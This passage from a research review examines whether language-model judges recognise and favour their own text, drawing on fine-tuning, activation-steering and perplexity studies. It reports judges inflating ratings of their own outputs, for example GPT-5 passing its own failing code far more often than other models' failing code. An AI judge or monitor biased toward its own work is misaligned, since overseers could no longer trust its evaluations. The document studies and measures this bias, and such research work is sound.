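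To test for the heuristic, St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. They compared each model's accuracy with its lead (its rating minus its rival's). Accuracy rose with the lead in all four formats, and the lead explained 23 to 34 per cent of the variation in a given model's accuracy on a given kind of task. When the pairs were in the user's turn, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points for every 100 points of lead.

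That slope is close to what the heuristic alone would produce. Under the standard Elo formula for such ratings, voters prefer the answer of a model with a lead of d points with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If a model always claimed as its own the answer voters would prefer, its accuracy would equal this probability. The table compares this probability, in per cent, with the line that St. Amand and colleagues fitted to their results.

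| Lead in rating points | Accuracy from quality alone | Fitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| +200 | 76 | 90 |
| 0 | 50 | 60 |
| −200 | 24 | 30 |

Quality alone would raise accuracy by an average of 13 points per 100 over this range. The match is only rough, because Arena voters judge different questions and their criteria for quality may differ from a model's.

The other evidence comes from asking the models which text was better, using almost the same prompt. When models compared pairs of texts, how often a model preferred its own text predicted how often it claimed to have written it, with an R² of 0.61 to 0.89 depending on the kind of task. When models judged single answers, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75, partly because most scores were close to 50, which left little variation to explain.

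These correlations alone do not prove that models infer authorship from quality. A strong model that recognized its own text would also score high on both questions, because its text is often better. Weak models are more informative, since a weak model that recognized its own text should identify it even when it rates the other text as better. Instead, several weak models identified the stronger model's text as their own.

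Davidson and colleagues suggest that this comes from training on human preferences. Such training teaches a model to produce answers that people rate highly, so the model may treat any highly rated answer as one it would have written. The models that Bai and colleagues tested seem to link quality with model names in a similar way. In their written reasoning, they often described GPT and Claude as top-tier and attributed well-written text to them.

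### Accuracy against equally rated models

If the quality heuristic were the whole explanation, accuracy would be 50 per cent whenever a model faced a rival with the same rating, but in most cases it was higher. The table shows the average fitted accuracy at a lead of zero and how many results were above 50 per cent. The last column counts the results whose whole 95 per cent interval was above 50 per cent. With text in the user's turn, there are 23 results for 20 models, because three models took the test both with and without written reasoning. The counts omit Qwen 2.5 7B, which has no Arena rating.

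| Format | Fitted accuracy (%) | Results above 50 | Clearly above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, user's turn | 59.9 | 21 of 23 | 17 |
| Single answers, user's turn | 54.0 | 19 of 23 | 19 |
| Pairs, assistant's turn | 59.8 | 12 of 12 | 9 |
| Single answers, assistant's turn | 51.6 | 8 of 12 | 8 |

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the fitted accuracies of five of them against an equally rated rival, with text in the user's turn (for Qwen and Claude, without written reasoning):

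| Model | Pairs (%) | Single answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0 | 45.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to recognize its own text when tested with pairs of answers, but not when tested with single answers. Claude Opus 4.1 does well on both tests, which makes it the strongest case for real recognition.

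Some of the fitted values are extrapolations. Llama 3.1 8B has a fitted accuracy of 64.3 per cent with pairs, but it never faced an equally rated rival, since it was the lowest-rated model and the next was 82 points higher. St. Amand and colleagues also examined pairs of models within 20 points of each other. Some models remained above chance, but the samples were small and more of the pairs matched models from the same developer. The correlations between a model's rating and its accuracy were between 0.58 and 0.80 with all rivals, but only between 0.03 and 0.27 in these close pairs. Much of the apparent advantage of strong models therefore comes from facing weaker rivals.

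A model may also prefer its own text to that of an equally rated rival. If it rates its own phrasing higher than Arena voters do, it will judge its own answer to be better, and the quality heuristic will then lead it to identify that answer as its own. Self-preference can thus produce what looks like self-recognition. The result shows that something besides publicly rated quality separates a model's own text from its rivals', but the analysis didn't control for taste, length or correctness, any of which could explain the difference.

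### Long programs and short ones

Length and documentation explain most of the self-recognition results for code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve Python exercises and then identify their own solutions. When the models judged one solution at a time, balanced accuracy was between 49 and 58 per cent for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Only two of those results remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

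When models had to pick out their own program from a pair, accuracy ranged from 29 to 84 per cent depending on the opponent. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 83.9 per cent of the time against DeepSeek-V3, but only 31.5 per cent against GPT-5. Its programs were usually longer than DeepSeek's and shorter than GPT-5's. Across 14 combinations of model and opponent, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own program was the longer one. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the shortest programs, stayed near 30 per cent against every opponent.

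GPT-5 identified its own program in 81.9 per cent of pairs against Grok 4 Fast, but a rule that always picks the longer program would have scored 97.5 per cent on the same pairs. GPT-5 was at chance against Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose programs included explanatory notes like its own. A model that chooses the longer or better documented program may be using the quality heuristic, treating length and notes as signs of quality. It could also have learned that it writes long programs, but that wouldn't explain why models that write short programs make the same choice.

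Barkhordar and Thapa also found that a prompt can easily reveal the answer. In a related task, judges had to say which of two programs a named model had written. An early version of the prompt listed the authors in the same order as their programs, and most judges scored 86 to 99 per cent from the order alone.

These researchers and St. Amand and colleagues asked only models from 2025 or earlier to identify their own text, so their results may understate how well the strongest current models can do this.

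### Implicit and explicit recognition

All these tests measure explicit recognition, in which a model must correctly answer a question about authorship. Recognition can also be implicit, when a model processes its own text differently but does not report the difference. A judge could then favour its own text while failing every test of explicit recognition.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next token as they read. Five large chat models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was most certain when reading its own answers. The difference was near zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. Llama 3.1 70B showed it only after chat training. The difference seems to arise partly because unexpected tokens make a model less certain about what follows, and its own text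 contains fewer of them. This process does not require the model to represent that it wrote the text.

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, also contain information about whether it wrote a text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on a model's activations could tell the model's own news summaries from human ones almost perfectly when the original prompt was included. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to use such information to help models answer correctly. They tested three models with about 8 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. When asked directly whether they had written a text, the models had average accuracies between 39 and 49 per cent.

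The researchers then took the activations at the last token of each text and found the 64 main directions along which they varied, once for the model's own texts and once for texts from another source. For a new text with activations h, they calculated

own score = ‖Vₛᵀh‖

other score = ‖Vₒᵀh‖

where the columns of Vₛ and Vₒ are the two sets of directions, and each score measures how much of h lies along one set. If the own score was higher, they pushed the model's activations towards the answer that claims the text, and otherwise towards the answer that denies it. Accuracy rose to 83 per cent for Qwen, 66 per cent for Llama and 88 per cent for DeepSeek.

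These gains show that the activations contain enough information to separate the texts, not that the models became aware of having written them. The calculation decides who wrote each text, and the edit makes the model give that answer. The separation is less surprising for human writing, where Qwen reached 99.5 per cent, than for text by Llama, where it reached 65.7. Another model's activations might separate the same texts just as well, since any good language model encodes style. It would be evidence of self-recognition if a model's activations separated its own texts from others better than an unrelated model's activations did.

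Ackerman and Panickssery identified a direction in Llama 3 8B's activations that was more active on the model's own texts. They could make the model claim or deny writing almost any text by adding or subtracting this direction, and removing it cut the model's claims of authorship from about 50 per cent to under 30. Stronger activity along the direction correlated with a higher probability of claiming the text in the chat model, but not in the version without chat training. The correlation was weak, at 0.11 for the chat model's own continuations.

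Their scoring also makes recognition look more explicit than it was. In the single-text test, they counted the model as right if it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human text, even if it would have answered "no" to both. By this measure, the chat model scored between 52 and 66 per cent on the four collections. Zhou and colleagues counted only the models' actual answers, which is probably one reason the similar Llama 3.1 8B averaged just under 49 per cent.

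Within a conversation, a model may be able to recognize its own text by more than its usual style. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) forced Claude models to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether they had meant to say it. They usually called it an accident. When he added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the forced answer, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended. The model apparently checked the answer against its own earlier activations.

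A judge that reads a finished summary in a new conversation has no such earlier activations to check. Putting the text in the assistant's turn might give it something similar, but the results are mixed. Claude Opus 4.1 did somewhat better with pairs when the text was in the assistant's turn rather than the user's (79.2 against 72.2 per cent), but worse with single answers (54.4 against 61.5 per cent). Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models use one mechanism to report inserted text and a different one to become more certain on their own text. A model can therefore have one kind of recognition without the other, so authorship may still affect its votes as a judge even if it scores near 50 per cent when asked directly.

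## Whether recognition causes preference

Even if a model reliably recognizes its own text, that may not be why it prefers it. Panickssery and colleagues proposed that language models favour their own text because they recognize it, and most later work on the question starts from their 2024 experiments. A correlation between recognition and preference doesn't show that one causes the other, because a model that follows the quality heuristic will claim whichever text it prefers as its own, even if it recognizes nothing. To test for causation, an experimenter has to change how well a judge recognizes its own text and see whether its preference changes too.

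### Three judges before training

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles from each of the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets, all with human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the smallest chat version of Llama 2 also summarized each article, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short lines for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers then showed each model an article with its own summary and one from another source, and asked in separate prompts which summary it had written and which it preferred. The scores below are the model's average confidence in its own summary across both orders of the two summaries, so 0.5 means no tendency either way.

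| Judge | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 was the best at recognising its own summaries, with an overall accuracy of 73.5 per cent, and it also preferred them most strongly, as the causal claim predicts. But its summaries were also the best. In 900 judgments by 20 annotators, people preferred them 57 per cent of the time over GPT-3.5's and 63 per cent of the time over Llama 2's.

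Panickssery and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's preference for its own summaries on CNN/DailyMail was out of proportion to their small advantage in quality. Even if GPT-4 always chose its own summary over the human one, it must have averaged about 0.87 against the other two models to reach 0.91 overall. However, human votes are noisy, and noise pulls a win rate towards 50 per cent. An unbiased judge that consistently noticed a small real advantage would therefore vote for GPT-4 far more often than people do. When Roytburg and colleagues re-ran the experiment with their control for judging errors, they found no self-preference in either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

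### Training judges to recognize their summaries

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to directly change how well the models recognize their own summaries. They trained on half the articles in a dataset and tested on the other half. Each training example showed an article, the model's own summary and a summary by a person or another model, and the model was trained to answer with the number of its own summary. Other runs used only 2 or 10 examples, or taught the model an unrelated task.

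These are GPT-3.5's scores when the training and test articles came from the same dataset:

| Training task | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN/DailyMail | Preference, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, 10 examples | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Recognition, 500 articles | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Choosing the longer summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
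| Choosing the one with more vowels | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Choosing the more readable one | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Always answering "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Preference rose almost exactly in line with recognition. The effect also appeared on the dataset not used for training. After training on CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 scored 0.76 for recognition and 0.79 for preference on XSUM. After training on XSUM, it scored 0.74 and 0.75 on CNN/DailyMail.

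Panickssery and colleagues report that both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached over 90 per cent accuracy at recognising their own output. The detailed scores support this for GPT-3.5 but not for Llama 2, which scored between 0.45 and 0.79 after training on 500 articles. Some of the Llama 2 figures also contradict one another. The version that learned always to answer "1" has a recognition score of 0.95 on CNN/DailyMail, yet it reversed its choice on 98 per cent of the pairs in that dataset when their order changed. A pair with a reversed choice can contribute at most 0.75 to the average, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. The study's evidence for a causal link therefore depends mainly on GPT-3.5.

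### What the control tasks rule out

Fine-tuning might make a judge favour its own text regardless of what the training teaches. The model that always answered "1" and another that learned to answer at random both scored about 0.5 on both questions, so learning to reply with a single digit does not by itself create a preference. This is a weak control, because a judge that always gives the same digit ignores the summaries.

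The tasks on length, vowels and readability are better controls because they require the model to compare two summaries. Training on length cut GPT-3.5's self-preference on CNN/DailyMail from 0.43 to 0.19, and training on readability cut it on XSUM from 0.58 to 0.40. If practice at comparing summaries were enough to create self-preference, all three tasks should have raised it.

The length task also shows that a model could not pass the recognition test by always choosing the longer summary, since the model that learned to do this chose its own CNN/DailyMail summary only 17 per cent of the time. But a model that always chose the shorter summary would have been right about 83 per cent of the time, so length could still explain much of the 96 per cent accuracy on that test.

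Panickssery and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper that such a shortcut would not undermine their claim. If a model recognizes its own text by its length, then length is part of how recognition works, not a rival explanation. That is reasonable, but "recognition" may then involve nothing more than a preference for short summaries. The vowel task adds little to the length task, since longer texts contain more vowels and the two tasks produced nearly the same scores.

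### Why the control models fall on the same line

When Panickssery and colleagues plotted preference against recognition, the control models, which were trained on length, vowels or readability, fell on the same line as the models trained for recognition. They present this as support for a causal link, because the relationship persists even when the training has nothing to do with authorship. For GPT-3.5, the three control tasks, two training datasets and two test datasets give 12 pairs of scores. Across these pairs, recognition and preference correlate at 0.98, and a change of 0.10 in one goes with a change of 0.10 in the other.

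This closeness also suggests a simpler explanation. After training on length, GPT-3.5 chose the other source's CNN/DailyMail summary in both orders on 75 per cent of pairs, whether it was asked which summary it had written or which it preferred. The length, recognition and preference prompts were nearly identical, with the same opening instructions, the same layout and a question beginning "Can you tell me which summary". The fine-tuned model may have kept choosing by length, as it had been trained to do, whatever the prompt asked.

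A model trained to recognize its own summaries may have gone on choosing them when asked about quality. If so, its preference score is a second measurement of recognition, which would explain why the two scores are nearly equal. If recognition were only one influence on preference, GPT-3.5 should sometimes have recognized its own summary and still preferred GPT-4's, which people liked better. But after training on CNN/DailyMail, it preferred its own 97 per cent of the time.

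The study did not test whether the recognition-trained model still picks its own summary when asked which one is worse. A model that favours its own text should pick the other summary, while one that has merely learned to select its own text would pick its own again.

The controls also show that the recognition score doesn't measure a model's ability to recognize its own text. A model that scores 0.17 can separate its own summaries from the others as well as a model that scores 0.83, but it gives the wrong answer. The line therefore shows that a model's claims of authorship are correlated with its stated preferences, but it can't show that an ability to recognize text causes the preference.

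### Ratings of single summaries

Panickssery and colleagues also had the fine-tuned models rate summaries one at a time, from one to five. This is better evidence for their claim, because a habit of choosing one of two summaries can't directly produce a rating. As before, the score is the model's rating of its own summary as a share of the two ratings combined. The table gives GPT-3.5's scores on XSUM after fine-tuning on the same dataset.

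| Training task | Against human summaries | Against Claude 2's summaries | Against GPT-4's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.499 | 0.496 |
| Recognition, 500 articles | 0.753 | 0.598 | 0.527 |
| Readability | 0.617 | 0.516 | 0.481 |
| Vowels | 0.545 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Length | 0.517 | 0.505 | 0.499 |

A score of 0.753 means the model rated its own summaries about three times as high as the human ones. Recognition training had the largest effect in every column, including the one for Claude 2, which the paper does not list as a source of training summaries. The effect was weaker when the training articles came from the other dataset. After training on CNN/DailyMail, the score against human summaries was 0.658, not far above the 0.623 from training on readability.

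These results suggest that training a judge to pick out a text can raise the rating it gives that text, but they don't show that authorship matters. The training rewarded GPT-3.5 for responding to any features that distinguished its summaries, and it may have come to treat those features as signs of a correct answer, and therefore of a good one.

### The test of the reverse direction

Preference could also cause recognition. If fine-tuning improved a model's writing, and the model claimed to have written whichever text was better, it would seem to recognize its own summaries more often. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues had judges compare summaries the models wrote before and after fine-tuning. The average preference for the new summaries was 0.46, and it exceeded 0.51 in only 22 per cent of the combinations of judge and dataset. The researchers excluded some fine-tuned models that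 could no longer write usable summaries and in some cases produced only the characters "1" and "2".

This rules out better writing as the cause. That was already unlikely, because the judges seem to have been tested on the original summaries, which fine-tuning could not have changed. A more plausible form of reverse causation is that training made the judge favor its existing summaries more, which then led it to identify them as its own. An experimenter could test this by training a judge to prefer its own text, without mentioning authorship, and then asking which text it wrote. The study trained models only on recognition, so it does not rule this out.

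### Teaching a judge to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with newer models and a more realistic judging task. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen 3.0 30B to recognize their own answers, using 100 prompts for each kind of text. Each model then ranked answers from all the models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. The answers that counted as a model's own were written before its fine-tuning, so their quality did not change and any change in their rank had to come from the judge.

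The best training condition used pairs of answers to open-ended requests, with both answers shown in the user's message. After this training, gpt-oss-20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, equivalent to moving them up one place on about three instructions in four. Qwen ranked its own answers 0.45 places higher. Training with single answers led to smaller gains, 0.14 places for gpt-oss-20B and 0.37 for Qwen, and the other conditions had weaker and less consistent effects.

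Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of its seven training runs, but it chose its own text more often in direct comparisons, by 31 percentage points on average. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that the small model may have had trouble turning a choice between two answers into a ranking. Noise is another possibility. gpt-oss-20B had the largest gain in the rankings, but its preference in direct comparisons rose by only 5 points on average. These averages cover several training conditions, so they are only roughly comparable with the best result, but they show that a judge's gain on one test of preference does not reliably predict its gain on another.

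A rise in self-preference after recognition training has at least two possible explanations. The judge may favour text that it now identifies as its own. Or training may have made it better at distinguishing styles, which would strengthen an existing preference for its own style. To distinguish between these explanations, St. Amand and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20B to identify Qwen 3.0 30B's answers as its own, and trained Qwen to do the same with gpt-oss-120B's answers. They chose the larger gpt-oss model because Qwen could too easily tell the smaller one's answers from its own.

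| Judge | Answers it learned to claim | Average rise in their rank (places) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | Its own | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen 3.0 30B's | 1.14 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | Its own | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | gpt-oss-120B's | 0.33 |

This is the stronger test because it separates the claim of authorship from the other features of a model's own text. When a judge learns to recognize its own answers, those answers are also in its usual style and contain its own mistaken beliefs. Each judge's preference shifted towards the model whose answers it had learned to claim, whereas a judge that had only become more sensitive to style should have favoured its own answers more after either kind of training. The control tasks of 2024 could not show this, because none of them changed which texts a model learned to call its own.

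The test still doesn't show that the idea of "self" is needed. While learning to claim Qwen's answers, gpt-oss-20B also learned to choose them, and it may have kept doing so when ranking answers by quality. Training worked best in the format most like the ranking task, which fits that explanation. A further test could train a judge to pick out the answers of "author A", with no mention of itself. If the judge then ranked those answers higher, the preference would come from learning to choose them and not from a claim of authorship. St. Amand and colleagues did not run this test. They also did not check whether the new rankings were less accurate, so the shift towards Qwen might have corrected an earlier underestimate of its answers.

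### A direction for authorship inside a model

Changing a model's activations while it reads avoids some of these problems, because the model learns no new habit of answering. Ackerman and Panickssery did this with the direction in Llama 3 8B that makes the model claim or deny writing a text. To find it, they began with 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, that the model had already identified confidently and correctly. A second prompt with differently worded answers left 290 pairs that it still got right. The direction v is the difference between the averages,

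v = average activation for own texts − average activation for human texts

with components removed that merely reflected answer options such as "A" and "B" or words such as "I" and "she". They scaled v to a length of 1. For an activation h, they could then strengthen or remove the signal:

strengthened activation = h + a × v

activation without the signal = h − (h · v) × v

Here a sets the strength of the push, and h · v measures how much of the signal is already present. The push worked best with a between 3 and 6, at around the middle of the model's layers. The push towards claiming had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task about people's names, so it was not just making the model answer yes, though the opposite push had a modest effect on that task.

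One variation comes close to the experiment needed to test the causal claim. Ackerman and Panickssery added the direction only to the words of a text as the model processed them, not at the point where the model gives its answer. They call this "colouring" the text. When the model was given two texts, colouring one could change which it labelled as its own.

An experimenter could colour one of two summaries in the same way and ask the judge which is better. The words would stay the same, and the judge would not have been trained to choose its own text, so if it preferred a summary more often when that summary was coloured, this would be good evidence that a signal of authorship affects judgment. Ackerman and Panickssery measured only claims of authorship, so their results show that the signal exists and can be controlled, but not that it influences preference.

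The direction may also represent more than authorship. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technically complex. Chat training tends to reward the first kind and discourage the second, so the model's representation of its own writing may overlap with its representation of good writing. If so, colouring a summary with the direction could raise its rating for reasons unrelated to authorship.

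In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in a model's activations that controls the preference itself. They had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own summaries with GPT-3.5's, and used three other models to decide which was better. They computed the direction from the difference between Llama's activations for biased and unbiased votes. With authorship hidden, adding this direction reversed 97 per cent of Llama's undeserved votes for itself, but also 87 per cent of the deserved ones. It reversed only 23 per cent of Llama's correct votes for GPT-3.5.

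The change therefore mostly affected votes for the judge's own summary, whether or not that summary was better. This could happen if the judge's activations marked the summary as its own, but also if they marked only its style or length. Barzdukas and colleagues did not test whether their direction also changes claims of authorship. If removing the authorship direction from a judge also removed its self-preference, the case that recognition causes the preference would be much stronger.

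### Judges without recognition training

The training experiments are fairly good evidence that teaching a judge to claim a text as its own can make it prefer that text. They don't show that recognition explains the preferences of ordinary judges, which have had no such training. An ordinary judge might be unable to recognize its own text, or might be able to recognize it but not use that information when asked about quality.

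For ordinary judges, most of the evidence is correlational. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary correlated with its confidence that the summary was better, at 0.41 on XSUM and 0.37 on CNN/DailyMail, where 1 means that the two rank the examples identically. Mahbub and Feng found a similar link in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025). They looked only at harmful cases, in which the judge's own answer was worse, and asked about authorship and preference in separate prompts. The correlation was 0.63 across about 6,700 cases.

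Restricting the comparison to harmful cases rules out the possibility that the judge preferred its answer and claimed to have written it because the answer was better. But a judge usually doesn't detect its own mistakes. It may prefer its wrong answer because it mistakes it for a good one, and claim to have written it for the same reason, as the quality heuristic predicts.

Judges show no self-preference when they assess selections instead of prose, which is a different kind of evidence. Each model's selections had a statistical signature, but Chae and colleagues think this setting hinders recognition, and they see the result as broadly consistent with the claim that recognition causes preference. The result is equally consistent with a preference for style.

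How well a model recognizes its text also limits how much self-preference recognition can explain. Consider the individual format, and suppose that authorship affects a verdict only if the judge would claim the text when asked. The largest possible effect occurs when the judge accepts every text it claims and rejects every other. Its acceptance rate for its own texts would then exceed its rate for equally good texts by others by

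largest advantage = share of own texts claimed − share of other texts claimed = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

St. Amand and colleagues found that models had an average balanced accuracy of 54 per cent in recognising their own single answers against equally rated rivals. At that accuracy, recognition can give a model's own answers an advantage of at most 8 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.1, at 61.5 per cent, the limit is 23 points. A realistic effect would be much smaller, because judges also respond to what a text says.

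GPT-5's self-preference on code appears to exceed this limit. In the LiveCodeBench experiment by Pombal and colleagues, it wrongly passed its own failures 36 percentage points more often than those of unrelated models. Barkhordar and Thapa found a balanced accuracy of at most 58 per cent for GPT-5 and four other models on single programs, which would allow a gap of at most 16 points. The two studies used different programming problems, and GPT-5 may recognize its longer programs more easily. Unless it does so much more easily, explicit recognition can't explain most of the gap. GPT-5 could still be responding to its own code in a way it does not report when asked, sharing the code's mistaken assumptions, or favouring a familiar programming style.

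## Familiar text and related models as an explanation

A judge can favour its own answers without recognizing them if it favours text it finds probable. A model generates text by picking probable tokens, so its own answers are usually among the most probable text it reads as a judge. If this explanation is right, self-preference is the most common case of a wider preference for familiar text, and a judge should also favour answers from other models that write similarly.

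### Perplexity

As a language model reads, it assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity turns the probabilities of n tokens into one number:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4. The perplexity is 2.2, so the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. If a writer replaces the second and third tokens with rarer synonyms, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.05, the perplexity rises to 5.6, even though the meaning is the same.

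In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found that language models judging news summaries preferred text with lower perplexity, which they called familiarity bias. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Oi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) compared model scores with human ones and found that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B overrated probable sentences and underrated improbable ones. The comparison with human scores matters because clumsy phrases and many factual errors are improbable, so familiar text is often better text.

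### Judges and voters at the same perplexity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri applied this idea to self-preference in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). They used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which users had voted on pairs of answers. Eight of the models in the data served as judges: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and six open models from 2023, such as Vicuna-13B.

Their measure of bias comes from research on fairness in hiring and lending, where a fair system should be equally likely to accept deserving candidates from any group. Here the groups are the judge's own answers and its opponents' answers, and an answer is deserving if people preferred it:

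bias = P(judge votes for own | people prefer own) − P(judge votes for other | people prefer other)

GPT-4 voted for its own answer in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where people preferred it, or 94.5 per cent. Where people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed with them in 118 of 278 pairs, or 42.4 per cent. The difference between these rates, which equals the legitimate rate plus the harmful rate minus 1, was 52 percentage points, the largest of the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also showed a clear bias, while three of the small models slightly underrated their own answers.

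GPT-4's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people preferred its answers in 88 per cent of these pairs. If its answer were really better in 95 per cent of pairs and voters chose the worse answer 10 per cent of the time, GPT-4 would win 86 per cent of the votes, and 68 per cent of the votes against it would be mistakes. Even a judge that always chose the better answer would then have a measured bias of 67 points.

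Some of the disagreements look like differences in taste. When asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only a list. The human voter preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

To test the effect of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the difference in perplexity between the two answers in each pair for a given judge. They grouped pairs with similar differences and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in each group. Four of the six open judges responded to perplexity more strongly than the voters did. For those four, the pattern was similar whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. All six assigned higher probability, on average, to their own answers than to other models' answers.

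A follow-up used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models as judges on data that contained none of their answers, so they could not favor their own. Perplexity still affected their judgments more strongly than people's. This is good evidence that the preference for familiar text extends to text a judge did not write.

Whether the preference is unfair is less clear, because errors in the human votes again pull the results towards 50 per cent. If the more familiar answer is better in 80 per cent of the pairs in a group, voters who err 15 per cent of the time will choose it in 71 per cent. A judge that makes no errors will choose it in 80 per cent, and will therefore seem to respond too strongly to perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues also could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they did not test the explanation on the judge with the largest bias.

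### Self-preference among equally familiar texts

If familiarity fully explains self-preference, a judge should treat its own text and other text of the same perplexity alike. Pombal and colleagues tested this for the nine open judges in their study by splitting the outputs each judge had evaluated into four equal groups by perplexity. They then recalculated the ratio of wrongly passed failures in each group, where 1 means no self-preference. The results are reliable only for the lowest-perplexity group, because the judges' own outputs rarely fell into the others.

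In the most familiar quarter, the ratio was 0.94 on IFEval, 1.03 on HealthBench and 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95 per cent interval 1.10 to 2.61). Familiarity may therefore explain nearly all self-preference on IFEval and HealthBench, where these judges showed little to begin with, but apparently not on code. The control is coarse because a judge's own programs may still be more familiar to it than the others in that quarter.

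The same nine judges also said whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for their own programs they claimed and 0.72 for those they didn't. This gap appears to support recognition over familiarity, but the quality heuristic could also produce it, because a judge that follows the heuristic would claim the faulty programs it finds convincing. Pombal and colleagues split only the judges' own outputs in this way, so their results don't show whether judges are equally lenient with other models' programs that they wrongly claim. Equal leniency would mean that actual authorship makes no difference.

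Perplexity is also a fairly weak predictor of individual votes. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the judge M-Prometheus-14B compared answers written in different languages. Its preferences correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge chose an English answer more often over a Chinese one than over another English one.

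### Models from the same family

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so text from one should be familiar to the others. The table again uses Pombal and colleagues' ratios, here to show how lenient six judges were on LiveCodeBench toward their own failures and toward those of related models, in each case compared with their leniency toward unrelated models' failures.

| Judge | Own failures | Relatives' failures |
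|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The two Claude judges and Llama 4 Maverick were about as lenient with related models' code as with their own, which suggests that their leniency comes from something the family shares. GPT-5 was clearly more lenient with its own code than with gpt-oss-120B's. Authorship itself could explain that difference, but GPT-5's own code is probably also more familiar to it.

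The pattern is not universal. Llama and Mistral judges did not favour models from their own families in the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues. In the image captions that Koyama and colleagues collected, models built on Qwen favoured one another in 9 of 12 combinations. If the combinations were independent, this would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models that inherited much of its training process.

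### A panel that never judges its own answers

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference and familiarity in the same experiment. For each of 194 prompts, four judges, one from each model family, compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge evaluated its own answers. For each family's answers, the table compares the support from that family's judge with the average support from the other three judges. A vote for an answer counts as 100 per cent support and a tie as 50. Rounding accounts for a small mismatch in the Llama row.

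| Family that wrote the answers | Own family's judge (%) | Other judges (%) | Difference (points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.6 to 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 5.0 to 10.2 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | 5.0 to 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 0.7 to 6.0 |

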